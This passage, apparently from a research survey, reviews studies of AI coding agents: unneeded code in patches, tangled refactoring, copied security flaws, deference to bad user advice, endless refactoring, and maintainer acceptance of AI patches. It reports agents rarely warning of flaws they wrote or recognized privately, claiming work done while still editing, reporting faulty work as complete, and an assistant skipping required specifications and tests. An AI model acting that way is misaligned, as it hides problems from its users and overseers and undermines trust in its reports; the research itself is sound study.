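Undoing the only code block in a patch brings the original problem back, so single-block patches always score 1 and inflate these averages. Half of the developers' patches are single-block. In patches with several blocks, the averages fall to about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. When every block counts equally, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' blocks were unneeded. The comparison between agents and developers comes out much the same each time, but a reviewer reading a patch with several blocks should expect more unneeded code than the average of 11% per patch suggests.

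Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix itself, and only 154 (4%) while exploring or debugging. They had predicted that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging, such as a message printed to test a theory. Agents remove this kind of code quite well, and the excess comes from what they treat as part of the solution.

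Models that solve about the same number of problems can differ a lot in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the problems, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that larger Claude models more often match the scope of the reference patch, while successful runs with Qwen models frequently go beyond it.

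### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

Suppose an agent adds the student discount and also makes the checkout reject orders for a negative number of items. If no test includes such an order, the method marks that block of code as unneeded, though the shop's owner might want it.

To catch such cases, Goel and colleagues re-examined the code blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded. For each block, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small programs that call the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran these programs on three versions of the project: one with the agent's full patch, one with that block undone, and one with the developer's patch. If undoing the block changed the results and the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, they changed the block's label to "needed". In the shop example, they would relabel the check for negative orders only if the developer's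 patch rejected those orders too.

Undoing the block changed the program's behavior in 89% of the agents' cases, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an input close to the tested ones. For 35% of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so these blocks then counted as needed. For 45%, it behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had added behavior that the developer's patch didn't have. Most of the remaining blocks had no visible effect.

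The same check strongly favors developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Any developer's block that visibly changes behavior matches automatically, and 84% of the developers' blocks that had failed the first check passed this one. The developers' average therefore rose much more than the agents'.

| What makes a code block needed | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
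| A test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| A test fails, or it matches the developer's behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| A test fails, or it changes behavior in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The bottom row comes from another check by Goel and colleagues that counts a block as needed if it has any visible effect. This check is too lenient because harmful additions also pass. The developer-matching check is too strict with agents because it penalizes a sensible safeguard whenever the developer left it out. Together, the results suggest that agents and developers are roughly level on these tasks, and a gap of two or even four points is weak evidence of a difference.

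Reviewers still need to check the agents' additions, because about one in ten of all the code blocks the agents wrote added behavior that the developer's version lacked. Nobody has yet asked human reviewers whether they would remove the blocks that the method marks as unneeded.

### Longer tasks leave more unneeded code

Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer, mostly feature-building tasks in five programming languages. The 932 successful patches had about 28 blocks each, compared with four or five on SWE-bench Verified. Here, 58% of the extra blocks were code and only 26% were tests. Average necessity precision was 0.797 for the agents and 0.785 for the developers, so about a fifth of each group's code blocks were unnecessary. Two models did significantly worse than the developers and none did significantly better.

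On these tasks, the models that solved more problems also left more unneeded code. The correlation between success rate and necessity precision was −0.59 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.866, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% with 0.730. Harder tasks don't explain much of this, because the correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, success rate and necessity precision were unrelated.

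This could mean that more capable models overdo large tasks, or that they handle cases the developers would want but the tests don't check. Goel and colleagues report the behavior check only for SWE-bench Verified, so the unneeded fifth on DeepSWE is an upper limit on the real excess. The correlation is also based on only 17 models.

The method works even less well where tests cover little of the code. On a third set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, the two models tested scored about 0.60 and the developers about 0.49. The tests probably don't check much of what the developers wrote, since experienced developers are unlikely to have written code that was half unnecessary.

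### Refactoring mixed into fixes

An assistant can add unneeded code without changing the design. Tian and colleagues looked at tangled refactoring. They used 128 issues from Java projects and confirmed that none was mainly a request to refactor. Twelve models, working in three agent programs, had produced 3,691 usable patches for these issues. The models are now old and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the study by Goel and colleagues, this one also included patches that failed.

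RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects more than 100 types of refactoring, found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of the human patches for the same issues. The agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and the humans averaged 1.75. The human figures are less precise because there were only 128 human patches, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

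The agents refactored less often than the humans. They used 73 types of refactoring against the humans' 46, but that comparison is misleading because there were 3,691 agent patches and only 128 human ones, and more patches will naturally include more types. Only two of the twelve models used more than 46 types on their own, even though each had at least 253 patches. All 73 types appeared in patches made with one agent program, SWE-agent, and the other two programs each produced fewer types than the humans did.

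The agents' most common refactoring was the small change of naming part of a long expression. Humans more often moved a group of lines into a separate method, which changes the code's structure more.

The amount of freedom an agent program gives the model doesn't fully explain how much it refactors, though Tian and colleagues suggest that more freedom leads to more refactoring. SWE-agent and OpenHands both let the model choose its own steps, but SWE-agent had the highest refactoring rate, at 26%, and OpenHands had the lowest, at 15%. Agentless, which follows fixed steps, was in between at 22%.

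Patches with tangled refactoring were less likely to compile into a runnable program. After adjustment for the model, agent program, task difficulty and patch size, their odds of compiling were 58% lower. If a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a similar patch with refactoring would have about a 30% chance. Tangled refactoring had no clear link to whether the patch resolved the issue.

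The type of refactoring made a big difference. Patches that refactored methods were less likely to compile and less likely to resolve the issue, while patches whose refactoring removed something did better on both measures. In one Java library, the right fix was to add a second version of a method, with an extra input. One agent instead added the input to the existing method, and the program no longer compiled because the library required a method with the original inputs.

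These are associations, so refactoring may not have caused all the failures. A confused agent might both restructure code and break it. RefactoringMiner also sometimes counts damage as refactoring. One agent pasted a test class over an unrelated file, and the tool recorded this as moving a class. Tian and colleagues removed two patches that had rolled a whole project back to an earlier version, because the tool had counted 1,122 refactorings in them. Smaller accidents of this kind could make refactoring look more harmful than it is.

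It is also hard to tell which refactorings a fix needed. Tian and colleagues had two language models judge the patches that contained refactoring. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged at least one refactoring as unnecessary or unsafe in 71% of these patches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 50%. No large group of people checked these judgments.

Tian and colleagues took the title of their paper from a much more extreme case. In a public project called balatro-rs, an agent was assigned an issue to remove three lines of unused code. It submitted 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files, which developers compared to a "buffer overflow", a serious type of security flaw. In another project, an agent was asked to increase a timeout to stop an unreliable test from failing. It added so much defensive code that the developers told it to make only minimal changes. Both cases are real pull requests that the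 paper uses as illustrations, and neither is among the 3,691 patches. They show that runaway refactoring happens, but the average of 0.66 refactorings per patch suggests that it is rare.

### How the results fit together

Agents can write a lot of unneeded code and still do no worse than people. Zhu et al. compare models' fixes with the smallest possible fix, which the human developers in Dallmeier's study didn't achieve either. Goel et al. and Tian et al. compare agents with human developers, which is a much easier standard to meet.

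Necessity precision can also miss excess that edit distance detects. If a model rewrites 60 neighboring lines and the fix is among them, all 60 lines form one block. Undoing the block brings the bug back, so the patch gets a perfect score. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair could have received a perfect score this way. Large hidden rewrites probably aren't common on SWE-bench Verified, though, since they would tend to make the agents' code changes longer than the developers', and the median model's changes were shorter.

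Zhu and colleagues' and Goel and colleagues' experiments also differed in working conditions and had no models in common. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were among the models that over-edited most in the planted-bug experiment, while the later GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest necessity precision of all 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.946. Newer models may over-edit less, or editing files in place may encourage smaller changes than retyping a whole function. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

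The low rate of tangled refactoring also makes sense because much of the excess isn't refactoring. By definition, refactoring leaves a program's behavior unchanged, but most of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues checked changed it. Extra checks and fallbacks were also the most common addition in the worst repairs of planted bugs, though rewritten calculations were almost as common. If these findings apply to the shop, an agent adding the student discount is more likely to include an unrequested check for negative prices than to merge the three price calculations.

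This evidence covers local edits and refactoring tangled into fixes, so it doesn't show whether assistants propose good architectural changes. Zhu and colleagues left such changes out, and the tests that Goel and colleagues used can't measure the later benefits of architectural changes. Tian and colleagues counted refactorings without measuring whether the design improved. For 942 of their 3,691 agent patches, the human developer had refactored while fixing the issue and the agent had not. In each of these cases, the agent may have shown sensible restraint or may have left a real design problem in place. An agent that follows a seriously flawed design without mentioning it can still get a perfect score on all of these measures.

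## Do assistants say when a design is bad, or already good enough?

Researchers test for silent deference by starting with a flaw they already know about, either in the code or in what the user says, and checking whether the assistant goes along with it and whether it mentions it. A related test starts with code that needs no more work and checks whether the assistant says so when a user keeps asking for changes. Very few of these experiments use bad designs. Most use bugs, security holes or wrong diagnoses, because a program can check those automatically.

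### Bad code as an example to follow

The earliest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that could only complete code (OpenAI later reused the name for its agent). They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 short programming problems, with mistakes such as off-by-one counts. Then they gave Codex a new problem, preceded by three solved ones that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions than after the correct ones. Instructing it in a comment to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

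The gap between the two conditions grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after bad examples, and attributes the growing gap to imitation. Codex had learned to predict how existing code continues, and buggy code is probably more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs. A model that predicts better will also imitate this pattern better. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the wrong examples had simply confused the model, because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

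A flaw does more damage when it is in the code the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models solved 41% to 55% of problems when the first part of the solution was sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. Their most common completions were often the same with or without the bug.

Programmers noticed the same problem with designs. *In-line assistance* (2023), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that an assistant can keep copying bad examples from the existing code. If a team adopts a new way of connecting its components, the assistant may keep suggesting the old way because most of the code still uses it. The consultants called this a "poisoned context" and had no good remedy.

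In the shop, the owner might decide that all prices should come from one shared function, and convert the checkout first. The phone screen and the invoice program still do their own calculations. An assistant adding a page for gift orders could follow the pattern in most of the existing code and write another separate calculation, which is what the owner is trying to get rid of.

An assistant has good reasons to treat existing code as evidence of what the user wants. A user who asks for a gift-order page doesn't mention how to name things or report errors, or which part of the program checks the input. The assistant can find most of these answers in the surrounding code, and a reviewer would complain if it ignored them. But the code records what people did, including their mistakes and habits they have since given up.

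### Newer agents still copy flaws

Agents built on much newer models can explore a project and run its tests, but they still copy flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only how secure the similar code nearby was.

Their more realistic experiment used 20 places in five C and C++ projects where programmers had once left a memory error. They removed the code at each place, described what it should do, and had an agent write it again. They also edited similar code elsewhere in each project so that it either had or lacked the relevant safety check. Finally, they ran the agent's code on an input that triggers the original error.

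All five agents did worse when the similar code was unsafe. The share of their solutions that compiled and survived the attack was lower by 25 to 49 percentage points, and by 35 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

In a second experiment with 96 tasks, three agents wrote a new web application in a project that already held other finished applications, which they didn't need to look at to do the task. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Copying therefore helps when the existing code is good. The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects, where the agents had to understand the surrounding code to do the task, as they usually must when they edit an existing program.

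The newer agents seem to copy more selectively than Codex did. Chen and colleagues showed Codex wrong solutions to other problems, and its new code got worse, as if it matched the general quality of whatever it read. When Sun and colleagues surrounded the task with security flaws of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent. The agents apparently look for code that does something similar and reuse its approach, including any missing check. This comparison is loose because the two experiments measured different things.

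Telling the agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to 39 to 55 points. This also suggests that the agents copy flaws as part of the conventions. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained when the agents were given a warning about bugs in existing code or a general reminder about security.

### Agents rarely mention the flaws they copy

Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about the unsafe code they had just written in the C and C++ projects. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents named the specific flaw in 70% of cases. In a separate copy of the same conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code this way. In 77% of cases, the agent said it had followed other code in the project, and that code had a similar flaw.

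The agents seldom mentioned the flaw when they handed over the work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 12% of its unsafe solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never warned of it.

The agents may have kept quiet about the flaws because they hadn't noticed them while writing. A question about bugs makes an agent look for them. The agents' explanations also came afterward and may not give the real cause, although the experiment shows that the surrounding code made the difference. A second look would probably have caught most of these flaws, but it might also have produced false alarms. Sun and colleagues didn't count those, since they questioned the agents only about unsafe code.

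A missing safety check in C is also easier to judge than most designs, because it is a mistake in almost any project, while the shop's three price calculations may be deliberate. Agents that rarely report such a clear mistake seem unlikely to be better at reporting a questionable design, but this experiment didn't test that.

### When the user is wrong

Users can also give an assistant bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested this by adding such advice to existing benchmarks. For the programming tasks, a model that had seen the correct fix wrote a plausible suggestion that pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. The suggestion was phrased as an opinion, and the correct fix still counted as correct, so an agent was not penalized for ignoring the advice.

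The table shows the share of problems that each agent solved on two benchmarks of real software issues.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, original | With bad advice | SWE-bench Pro, original | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
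| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 37.2% |

Bad advice made nearly every agent worse, though the agents could still solve most of the problems they could solve before. The stronger models weren't clearly more resistant to it. Wu and colleagues ran Claude and GPT on only a sample of the tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

They also had a language model read the records of the runs and classify the cases in which an agent wrongly complied. In 54% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent had accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. It had expressed doubts but complied anyway in only 2% to 19%.

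Agents in a simulated customer-service benchmark more often noticed the problem but didn't mention it. In their private reasoning, they recognized the flaw in the customer's idea in an average of 92% of conversations. Three Gemini models never told the customer about the flaw in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had recognized it. Although the benchmark doesn't cover programming, it shows that an assistant can notice a problem and not mention it, which needs a different remedy from never examining the advice.

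Running tests let the programming agents recover from some of the bad advice. Even when Wu and colleagues ordered them to follow it, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. But tests often don't reveal a poor design. If the shop's owner suggests copying the price calculation into the gift-order page, every test can still pass.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested more directly whether agents stay silent. He checked whether an agent goes along with a user who insists on something the project's own documentation contradicts, without mentioning the contradiction. He tried 14 combinations of model and agent program, with six replies from each. Claude Code, and the models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in another agent program, never went along silently. Codex went along silently all six times. Gemini 3.5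 Flash did so three times in Google's own agent program and six times in the other one, so the agent program may also affect the result.

With only six replies, an agent that silently went along 30% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of a perfect record. The spread from zero to six is too wide to be only luck, but six replies are too few to rank the agents in between. The test also gives the agent a document to cite, which makes objecting easier than when it has only its own judgment to go on.

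*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested models' judgments about design on 700 pieces of code. Some had "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as a class that does far too much. In one version of the prompt, the user falsely claimed that an analysis tool had found nothing wrong and asked the model to confirm this. The models then found 0% to 18% of the real smells, depending on the model and the type of smell. When the prompt described the user's claim as unverified and required the model to list evidence first, the models found 35% to 63%.

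Fahad and colleagues emphasize a different figure, a "false alignment rate" that often exceeds 90%. But about 82% of the code was clean, so the figure must include many answers that were right to agree with the user. The prompts also told the models which answer to give, so some of the effect may be simple instruction-following. Both models were old and small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a current agent would behave.

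Few studies directly test whether assistants object to bad designs. None of these experiments measures how often a current agent objects when a user proposes a poor architecture for a working project. Such a test would also need to include sound proposals, because otherwise an assistant that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

An assistant's objection can also turn out badly. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a grading program in which every screen had its own copy of the scoring rules. The developer wanted to move the rules into one shared part, but the assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and the developer accepted. That afternoon, the project needed a second grading system. The copies drifted apart, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results without any error message. The rules were merged that night.

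The assistant's advice resembled Google's rule against building for needs that don't exist yet, and the new grading system came only hours later. But the scoring rules were already repeated on every screen, so the developer's proposal addressed an existing problem as well as a possible future one. The assistant should at least have mentioned how much extra work the duplication would cause if the rules changed.

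### When the code is already good enough

An assistant should also say when a design needs no more work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to refactor the same code over and over to see whether they would do this. The code consisted of 50 short Java solutions to textbook problems, 13 to 229 lines each, and 10 highly graded student projects with 16 to 34 files each. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

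Another language model played an inexperienced developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change, where or why. The agent kept its memory of the conversation, so it had a record of the work it had already done. Repeating this for 60 programs with each of five models gave 3,000 turns.

The agents edited the code in 85% of turns and left it unchanged in the other 454. Jiang and colleagues think a good agent would either leave the code alone from the start or clean it up on the first request and make no edits after that. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at turn 3.2 on average, and Sonnet 4.6 at about turn 5. The GPT models averaged close to turn 10, the value also assigned to runs that never stopped editing.

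They then described the excess with six signals. The figures below are for the short programs. "Elements" are named parts of the code, such as classes and methods.

| Signal | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Churn before stopping | Lines changed up to the first turn without an edit, divided by the program's original length | 8.2 (Sonnet 4.6) to 31.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Churn after stopping | The same ratio for all later turns | 0 (GPT-5.4, which never stopped) to 6.7 (Opus 4.8) |
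| Edits despite a claim to be done | Share of turns with such a claim in which the agent still edited | 4% (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) to 36% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Abandoned additions | Elements per program that the agent added and later removed | 1.5 (GPT-5.5) to 13.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Restored deletions | Elements per program that the agent deleted and later brought back | 0.02 (both Claude models) to 1.32 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
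| Repeated edits | Share of changed elements that the agent had already changed in an earlier turn | 4% (Opus 4.8) to about 25% (the highest GPT model) |

A churn of 31 means that GPT-5.4 changed 31 lines for every line in the original program. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, but by then its churn was already 9.4, about the same as GPT-5.5's over nearly ten turns. Opus 4.8 also changed the most after its first stop. On the student projects, churn before stopping was only 0.5 to 0.9, partly because these programs were much longer.

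Most of the edits made the programs bigger. Opus 4.8 added 42 elements to the average short program and removed 7. GPT-5.5 split off a new function or class 8 times per short program and merged one back 0.3 times. Complexity and code smells fell sharply after the first request but hardly improved after that, while the classes became more dependent on each other, so the later cleanups mostly weren't useful.

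The agents could say that the work was done. In the 454 turns without an edit, they openly declined in 83%, called the code good enough in 47% and asked for a concrete goal in 61%. In many replies, they did more than one of these.

The third signal is less reliable than the others. An agent that makes one last edit and then reports that nothing is left to do hasn't contradicted itself, but the keyword search used to detect these claims could count it as a contradiction. The low rates for the GPT models are also misleading. GPT-5.4 edited the short programs in every turn, including every turn in which it claimed to be done, so its reported rate of 16% makes sense only if runs without any such claim counted as zero. The Claude models may therefore look more inconsistent mainly because they said they were finished more often.

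The user asked for all these edits, so they aren't overreach. A reasonable agent might take a fourth request as a sign that the user sees a problem it has missed. But an agent that suspects this should ask what the problem is, and the agents usually edited instead. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme user, and they didn't check whether the programs still worked afterward. Requests with specific directions, modeled on those of experienced developers, led to even more change, but more concrete requests call for more editing. The pattern also appeared in large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch, where the changes were much smaller relative to the size of the code.

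### What happens when agents keep building

One copied flaw may be easy to fix, but later changes can build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints, in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. The problems specify only how the program must behave, so the agent has to choose the design and work with it as new requirements arrive.

No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better. The benchmark also measures how much complexity is concentrated in a few places and how much of the code is redundant. Both got worse as agents extended their programs, and faster than in the histories of a sample of maintained Python projects. Prompts about quality improved the early code but didn't stop the decline. The comparison somewhat favors the human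 projects, because people had kept them maintainable, while the agents had no reviewer.

Mistakes carry over in a similar way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests and sometimes reported faulty work as complete. When they did, the next request failed far more often. If the fault was repaired first, the next request was as likely to succeed as if the earlier work had been correct. A warning is therefore much more useful before the next change than after it.

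The same experiment suggests that false alarms do little harm. When a supervisor wrongly rejected correct work, the work still passed about 98% of the time after the agent tried to repair it. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct results reduced the share of work completed by at most two percentage points. But these figures measure only whether the program still worked. The churn that Jiang and colleagues measured suggests that needless repairs could still add a lot of extra code.

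Studies of real projects also suggest that code becomes more complex after a project adopts AI coding tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that didn't, before and after adoption. The complexity measure rose by 35% in projects where an agent was the first AI tool, and by 43% in projects that had already used an AI-assisted editor. Duplicated code didn't clearly increase in either group. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor, also found a lasting rise in complexity, along with a temporary gain in speed. The results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before it had an agent.

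*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a finding by the company GitClear that the share of copied and pasted code rose over the period it studied, while the share of code that programmers moved or refactored fell. There was no comparison group, so AI tools may not be the cause. The review also describes a study of thousands of GitHub projects in which many of the problems introduced by AI-written commits remained in the latest version.

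As in Tian and colleagues' study, the agents' most common refactorings in *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) were small ones, namely renaming variables and changing their types. Low-level changes made up 28% of the agents' refactorings, only slightly more than the 24% for humans. *Agentic Refactoring* recommends that developers find the structural problems themselves and let agents do the restructuring. This helps when an agent doesn't point out design problems, but only if the developer understands the design well enough to find them.

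### Silence and speed

Code can decay because each change is worse or because there are more changes. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 5 of them copy a flawed pattern. If an assistant helps the team make 150 changes of the same quality, 7 or 8 will copy it. If the team still makes 100 changes but the assistant copies flaws twice as often, 10 changes will copy the pattern.

The projects that had already used an AI editor help separate these causes. After they adopted agents, their commits rose by only 3% and the lines they added fell by 6%, and neither change was statistically significant. Yet the complexity of their code, adjusted for its size, rose by 43%, which suggests that fast output isn't the whole explanation. But the standard errors are large enough that the true rise in complexity could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, and the number of lines added could have grown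 by as much as a third.

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that individual changes can be worse. Sun and colleagues kept the task the same, so a larger number of changes can't explain why agents wrote less secure code near insecure examples. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* also worked through a fixed set of requirements.

When assistants produce code faster, people have less time to notice what they leave out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers merged pull requests at a rate about 12% higher when they started using AI, and at 1.5 times their earlier rate with continued use. Reviewers couldn't keep up with the demand. The rates of undone changes and of fixes after merging stayed flat, so the extra code didn't cause noticeably more failures. But these rates are a poor measure of design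 quality, because people rarely undo a working patch for making the structure slightly worse.

Nobody has measured how much of the growing complexity comes from assistants not reporting design flaws. To find out, researchers could have the same agent extend the same projects with and without a requirement to report serious flaws. A developer would then act on the reports. If the reports made little difference to the code a year later, the cause would be bad design choices or a lack of time to fix them.

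The grading program shows that software can decay even when the assistant speaks up about its design. The assistant had openly argued for leaving the rules where they were. But while the broken screens were being repaired, it made a series of changes without the specifications and tests that the team's process required, and nothing stopped it. Only 5 of that day's 39 code commits came with a specification. Nobody could see the gaps until afterward, when they were obvious in the project's history.

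## Which AI changes do developers accept?

Companies and researchers often judge AI-written code by how much of it developers accept. But "accepting" a change can mean four different things.

Suppose an assistant suggests a line for the shop's checkout that takes 10% off for students. If the programmer accepts it, that shows only that the line looked useful at that moment, perhaps as something to edit. If the line is still there a month later, it probably works, though it may have stayed only because nobody has looked at it since. An owner who merges a pull request containing the line wants the change but may not have read the code. The most informative evidence is the decision of a maintainer who reads the patch closely and considers whether it belongs in the project. Even that decision is made before anyone has had to build on the code.

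### Maintainers who didn't know who wrote the patch

Most coding benchmarks count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that maintainers would often reject such patches. In the larger experiment, from March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest.

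METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. It also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers either approved each patch or requested changes. METR made the task a little easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to demand tests. Patches that failed the benchmark's own tests counted as refused.

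The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. Since a model couldn't be expected to reach 100%, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate gets a corrected score of 0.34/0.68, or 50%.

After this correction, the models' test scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than their scores from maintainers, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

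The correction is imprecise because it depends on only 47 patches. If they were a random sample, the true approval rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%, and the corrected score in the example could be from 43% to 63%. Some maintainers may also have recognized human patches from their project's history, which would make the models look worse. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so it may depend a lot on the individual maintainers or projects.

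Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the problem, some broke unrelated code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers approved barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

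Maintainers could have chosen the "poor quality" category because they disliked the formatting or because they objected to an unrequested restructuring, so the results don't show how often they refused a patch for overreach.

The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would usually read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the faults. In its earlier, smaller study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of the 15 patches its researchers read was ready to merge. Those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average.

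### Newer models and stricter criteria

The models in METR's larger experiment date from 2024 and 2025. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and each task took them over 40 hours. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch, called blockers, and the qualities they would like to see. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Other patches score points for each criterion they meet, with more points for more important criteria.

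Some criteria limit a patch's scope. A program can check which files and how many lines the patch changes, and a language model can check whether the edits stay inside a particular function. Lu and colleagues list unnecessary refactoring among the problems these checks should catch.

One task shows how a patch can work and still be badly designed. The model had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but printed the rest to the same place without it. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had decided that this flaw was enough to block a patch.

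Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 in third place with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

Maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge 49.1% of Fable's patches. A patch with no blockers can still lose points for lesser faults, so the share without blockers is at least 49.1% and probably higher. The maintainers also wrote the criteria beforehand but didn't read these patches. Programs and language models applied the criteria.

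FrontierCode scores depend heavily on which tasks Cognition includes. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. The scores therefore can't show how much models have improved since METR's experiment, which used different tasks and a different kind of score.

The new version also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. In one of Cognition's examples, the user reports a bug in one part of the code, and a thorough agent also finds and fixes the same bug in a similar part nearby. By that standard, an assistant that adds the student discount only at the checkout might fail if the maintainer thinks all three price calculations implement one rule. If the maintainer thinks they are separate rules, an assistant that edits all three might instead fail the scope check. The benchmark can grade either case because a maintainer has already decided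 what the patch should cover, whereas the shop's assistant has to work that out or ask.

### What a merge leaves out

Maintainers of public projects merge most pull requests from coding agents, but a smaller share than they merge from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found merge rates of 76.8% for five agents and 82.8% for human developers. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked only at pull requests with some human involvement, in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, and found that maintainers merged 63% of the agents' pull requests. The choice of projects can apparently change the merge rate more than whether an agent or a person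 made the pull request.

Developers often merge pull requests that they submitted themselves. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), this was true of 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. Such a merge shows that the submitter was satisfied, but not that anyone else checked the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, describes an audio project whose owner opened a pull request with a 19-line fix by Codex and merged it four minutes later without review or comment.

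Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests and found no visible feedback or edits by reviewers in 79% of them. The same was true of 165 of the 167 Codex pull requests. Some maintainers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticize, but the records don't show whether anyone read it.

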